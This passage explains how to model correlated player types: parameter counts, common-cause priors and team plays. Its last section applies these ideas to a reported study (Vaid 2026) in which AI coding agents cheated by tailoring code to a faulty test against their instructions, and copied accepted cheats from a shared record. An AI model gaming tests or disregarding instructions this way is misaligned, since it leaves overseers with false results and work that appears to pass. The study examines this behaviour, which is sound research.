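A modeller who finds or expects dependence can use a richer type distribution. The table gives the number of free parameters in the distribution for five other players with ten types each. A distribution over ten types has nine free parameters because the probabilities must add up to 1.

| Type distribution | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| Independent types | 45 |
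| Three common causes, with independent types given the cause | 137 |
| A correlated pair and a correlated trio, independent of each other | 1,098 |
| Full joint distribution | 99,999 |

The full joint distribution can represent any dependence, and the correlated posterior described earlier can use it. But most of the 100,000 combinations will never occur in a record of realistic length, so their estimated probabilities will come almost entirely from the prior. Albrecht and Stone suggest splitting the players into small groups, with high correlation inside each group and little between groups. This requires the modeller to know which players belong in the same group, and there are ten ways to split five players into a pair and a trio.

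Another option is to list types for whole teams. Albrecht and Stone describe a method by Bowling and McCracken for a robot that joins an unfamiliar soccer team. The robot has a book of "plays", each of which gives every role a sequence of synchronised actions and sets conditions for starting and stopping. It compares the team's observed actions with each play and chooses the best match. A distribution over 20 plays has only 19 free parameters, however many players there are. Team plays can also make individual behaviour easier to interpret, because one player's movements may be uninformative or misleading on their own. However, somebody has to write the plays, and a team that improvises may not match any of them.

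The common-cause model adds a hidden variable c, such as the school that trained the players, and treats types as independent once c is known:

P(θ₂, …, θ₆) = Σ P(c) × P₂(θ₂ | c) × … × P₆(θ₆ | c).

With three possible causes, the model has two free parameters for the probabilities of the causes. It has nine more for each of the five players under each cause, which adds 135 and brings the total to 137.

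The prior from the venture with two partners has this form. With probability 0.4 a common source makes both partners As, with probability 0.4 it makes both Bs, and with probability 0.2 there is no common source and each is an A with probability 1/2. Player 2 cooperates with probability 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 in the three cases, so after player 2 cooperates once, the probabilities of the cases become 0.72, 0.08 and 0.2. The chance that player 3 is an A is therefore 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, the same as from the full table.

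For fixed types, the general rule is

P(c | H) ∝ P(c) × ∏ [Σ Pⱼ(θⱼ | c) × Lⱼ(H, θⱼ)],

where the product runs over players, the sum runs over each player's types, and Lⱼ is the likelihood of player j's actions. The modeller can update beliefs about each player separately under each cause, and never has to list the combinations of types.

Modelling the dependence through its causes saves parameters only if there are few causes. In the example where player 1 is an A exactly when players 2 and 3 match, each of the four possible combinations needs its own cause. The model then has 15 free parameters, while the full joint distribution has only 7. The modeller also has to choose the number of causes, and different sets of causes may fit the same data equally well.

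Few of the methods that Albrecht and Stone reviewed allow for correlated choices. In their tables, all 21 entries for agents that reason about each other's reasoning assume that players choose independently, as do all 13 for graphical models of decisions. But of the 14 entries on modelling groups, 10 drop the assumption and 2 drop it in part. Of the newer methods described above, Zhu and Lin's method assumes independence and *RecBayes* does not.

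### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

A recent study of AI agents contains dependence through observed actions and possibly also dependence from a shared model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test. The study includes 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, but the first 14 all used one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

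In one experiment, teams of 4 or 16 agents worked for three rounds. Each agent could open a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, marked to show whether the system had accepted it. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

Independent types can reproduce this pattern. Each agent needs only a type that usually cheats after seeing an accepted cheat and usually doesn't otherwise. The agents choose separately in each round, and cheating spreads because they all react to the record.

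The difference between 94% and 4% does not prove this on its own, because a problem that makes cheating tempting would produce both more cheats in the record and more new cheaters. So Vaid also wrote the record in advance and changed one feature at a time. For gpt-5.6-luna, adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96%. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Since Vaid controlled what the agents saw, these differences must come from the record.

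In the first round of the team experiment, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated. Observation cannot explain this, because the record was empty. Vaid traced most of the cheating to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents working alone with this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. The agents had the same model and instructions, and many responded in the same way.

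Agents can cheat often without their cheating being correlated. If each agent cheats independently with probability 0.33, about 20% of teams of four will have no cheaters and about 1% will have four. Higher shares of both would be evidence of correlation within a round. The modeller should compare teams that worked on the same problem, because all agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems than on others.

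If agents run the same model and the modeller doesn't know which one, their types are correlated from the modeller's point of view. With an accepted cheat in view, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Suppose two agents run the same model, which is equally likely to be gpt-5.6-luna or Claude Opus 5.5, and each sees one accepted cheat. If gpt-5.6-luna cheats 96% of the time and Claude never does, both agents cheat with probability 0.5 × 0.96² = 0.46. If their types were independent, the probability would be 0.48² = 0.23. The shared model is the common cause, so this source of correlation disappears once the modeller knows which model the agents run.

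Shared past experience can also make agents' choices correlated. In another experiment, agents solved a second problem in the same conversation, starting with an empty record. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. Suppose that in half of all pairs both agents had seen an accepted cheat, and in the other half both had started the first problem with an empty record. Both agents would then cheat in about 30% of pairs, compared with 26% if their choices were independent. A modeller who had only the record for the second problem would find a correlation that the earlier record explains.

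Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. Some of this difference may come from neighbours who saw the same failures and came up with the cheat separately, rather than from copying. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with 2 of 314 agents with an empty record. Such cheating is still a reaction to observed play, but a modeller who recorded the cheats and not the failures would mistake it for imitation.

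Agents that run the same model can also act differently when they have different roles. When gpt-5.6-luna reviewed its teammates' code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Workers running the same model then saw these cheats, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 workers cheated anyway.
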